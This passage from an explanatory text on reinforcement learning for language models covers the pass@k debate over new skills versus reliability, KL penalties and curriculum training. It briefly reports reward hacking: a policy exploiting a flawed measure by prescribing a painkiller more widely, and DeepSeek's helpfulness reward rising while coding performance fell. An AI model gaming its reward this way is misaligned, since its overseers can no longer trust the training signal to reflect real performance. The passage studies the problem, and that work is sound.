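A strong penalty preserves the doctors' bias, while one weak enough to remove it also lets the policy exploit the fault in the measure by prescribing the painkiller more widely. The best compromise cures only about 2 per cent more of the patients than imitation does. A clinic that looked only at its patients' answers would see steady improvement down the table.

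DeepSeek's reward for helpfulness came from a model trained on another model's preferences. As training went on, the reward kept rising while performance in programming contests fell. The team therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning. For tasks without a reliable measure, it relied on human-annotated examples and kept reinforcement learning short.

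### How far training departs from the starting model

According to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reinforcement learning on checkable answers has become the main way to train reasoning models after pretraining. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches a model anything new or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that reinforcement learning mainly improves reliability. They measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models were better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128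 attempts.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a model solves one problem in 30 per cent of attempts and another in 2 per cent, and training changes these rates to 90 and 0.1 per cent. Average accuracy with one attempt rises from 16 to 45 per cent. With 128 attempts, the expected share of problems solved falls from 96 to 56 per cent, because the trained model is much less likely to solve the second problem.

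Yue and colleagues also found that the base model was already quite likely to write the trained models' solutions. They read the reasoning behind rare correct answers to check for lucky guesses, and most of the problems had at least one sound solution. A penalty with a weight of 0.001 left accuracy with one attempt about the same but made pass@128 much lower, so it did not preserve the base model's range. Imitating a stronger model did extend the range of problems that a model could solve.

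A more recent result is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt accuracy of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. Solving 20 and then 19 of 30 problems would give those pass@64 scores, so the drop may be only one problem.

Other researchers argue that the right training can go further. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) starts from the fact that a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. In DeepSeek's method, for example, if all 16 answers are equally wrong, none is better than the average, so the model has nothing to learn from. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has a 0.16 per cent chance of getting at least one correct answer in a group of 16. If practice on easier problems first raises its success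 rate to 1 in 20, that chance becomes 56 per cent.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) cites another argument that reinforcement learning can teach a model new skills, from Yuan and colleagues' *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). They taught a model simple operations on strings of text, then used reinforcement learning to train it on combinations of those operations. The model learned to carry out longer combinations than any it had been trained on.

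On long tasks, it is hard to tell a new skill from greater reliability at existing ones. If a solution takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 30 per cent of the time, it will complete the solution about once in 170,000 attempts. Even with 1,024 attempts, it would almost certainly fail every time and appear unable to solve the problem. If training raises each step to 90 per cent, the model succeeds 35 per cent of the time, although it could already do every step. Yue and colleagues' experiments also used models of at most 32 billion parameters, and they leave open whether much longer training would change the result.

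Making the policy more reliable is enough to remove many shared biases. In the dosing example, 5 per cent of doctors already prescribed the better dose, so training only had to make that choice more common. If every doctor had prescribed the high dose, the policy would first have had to try a dose that none of them used.
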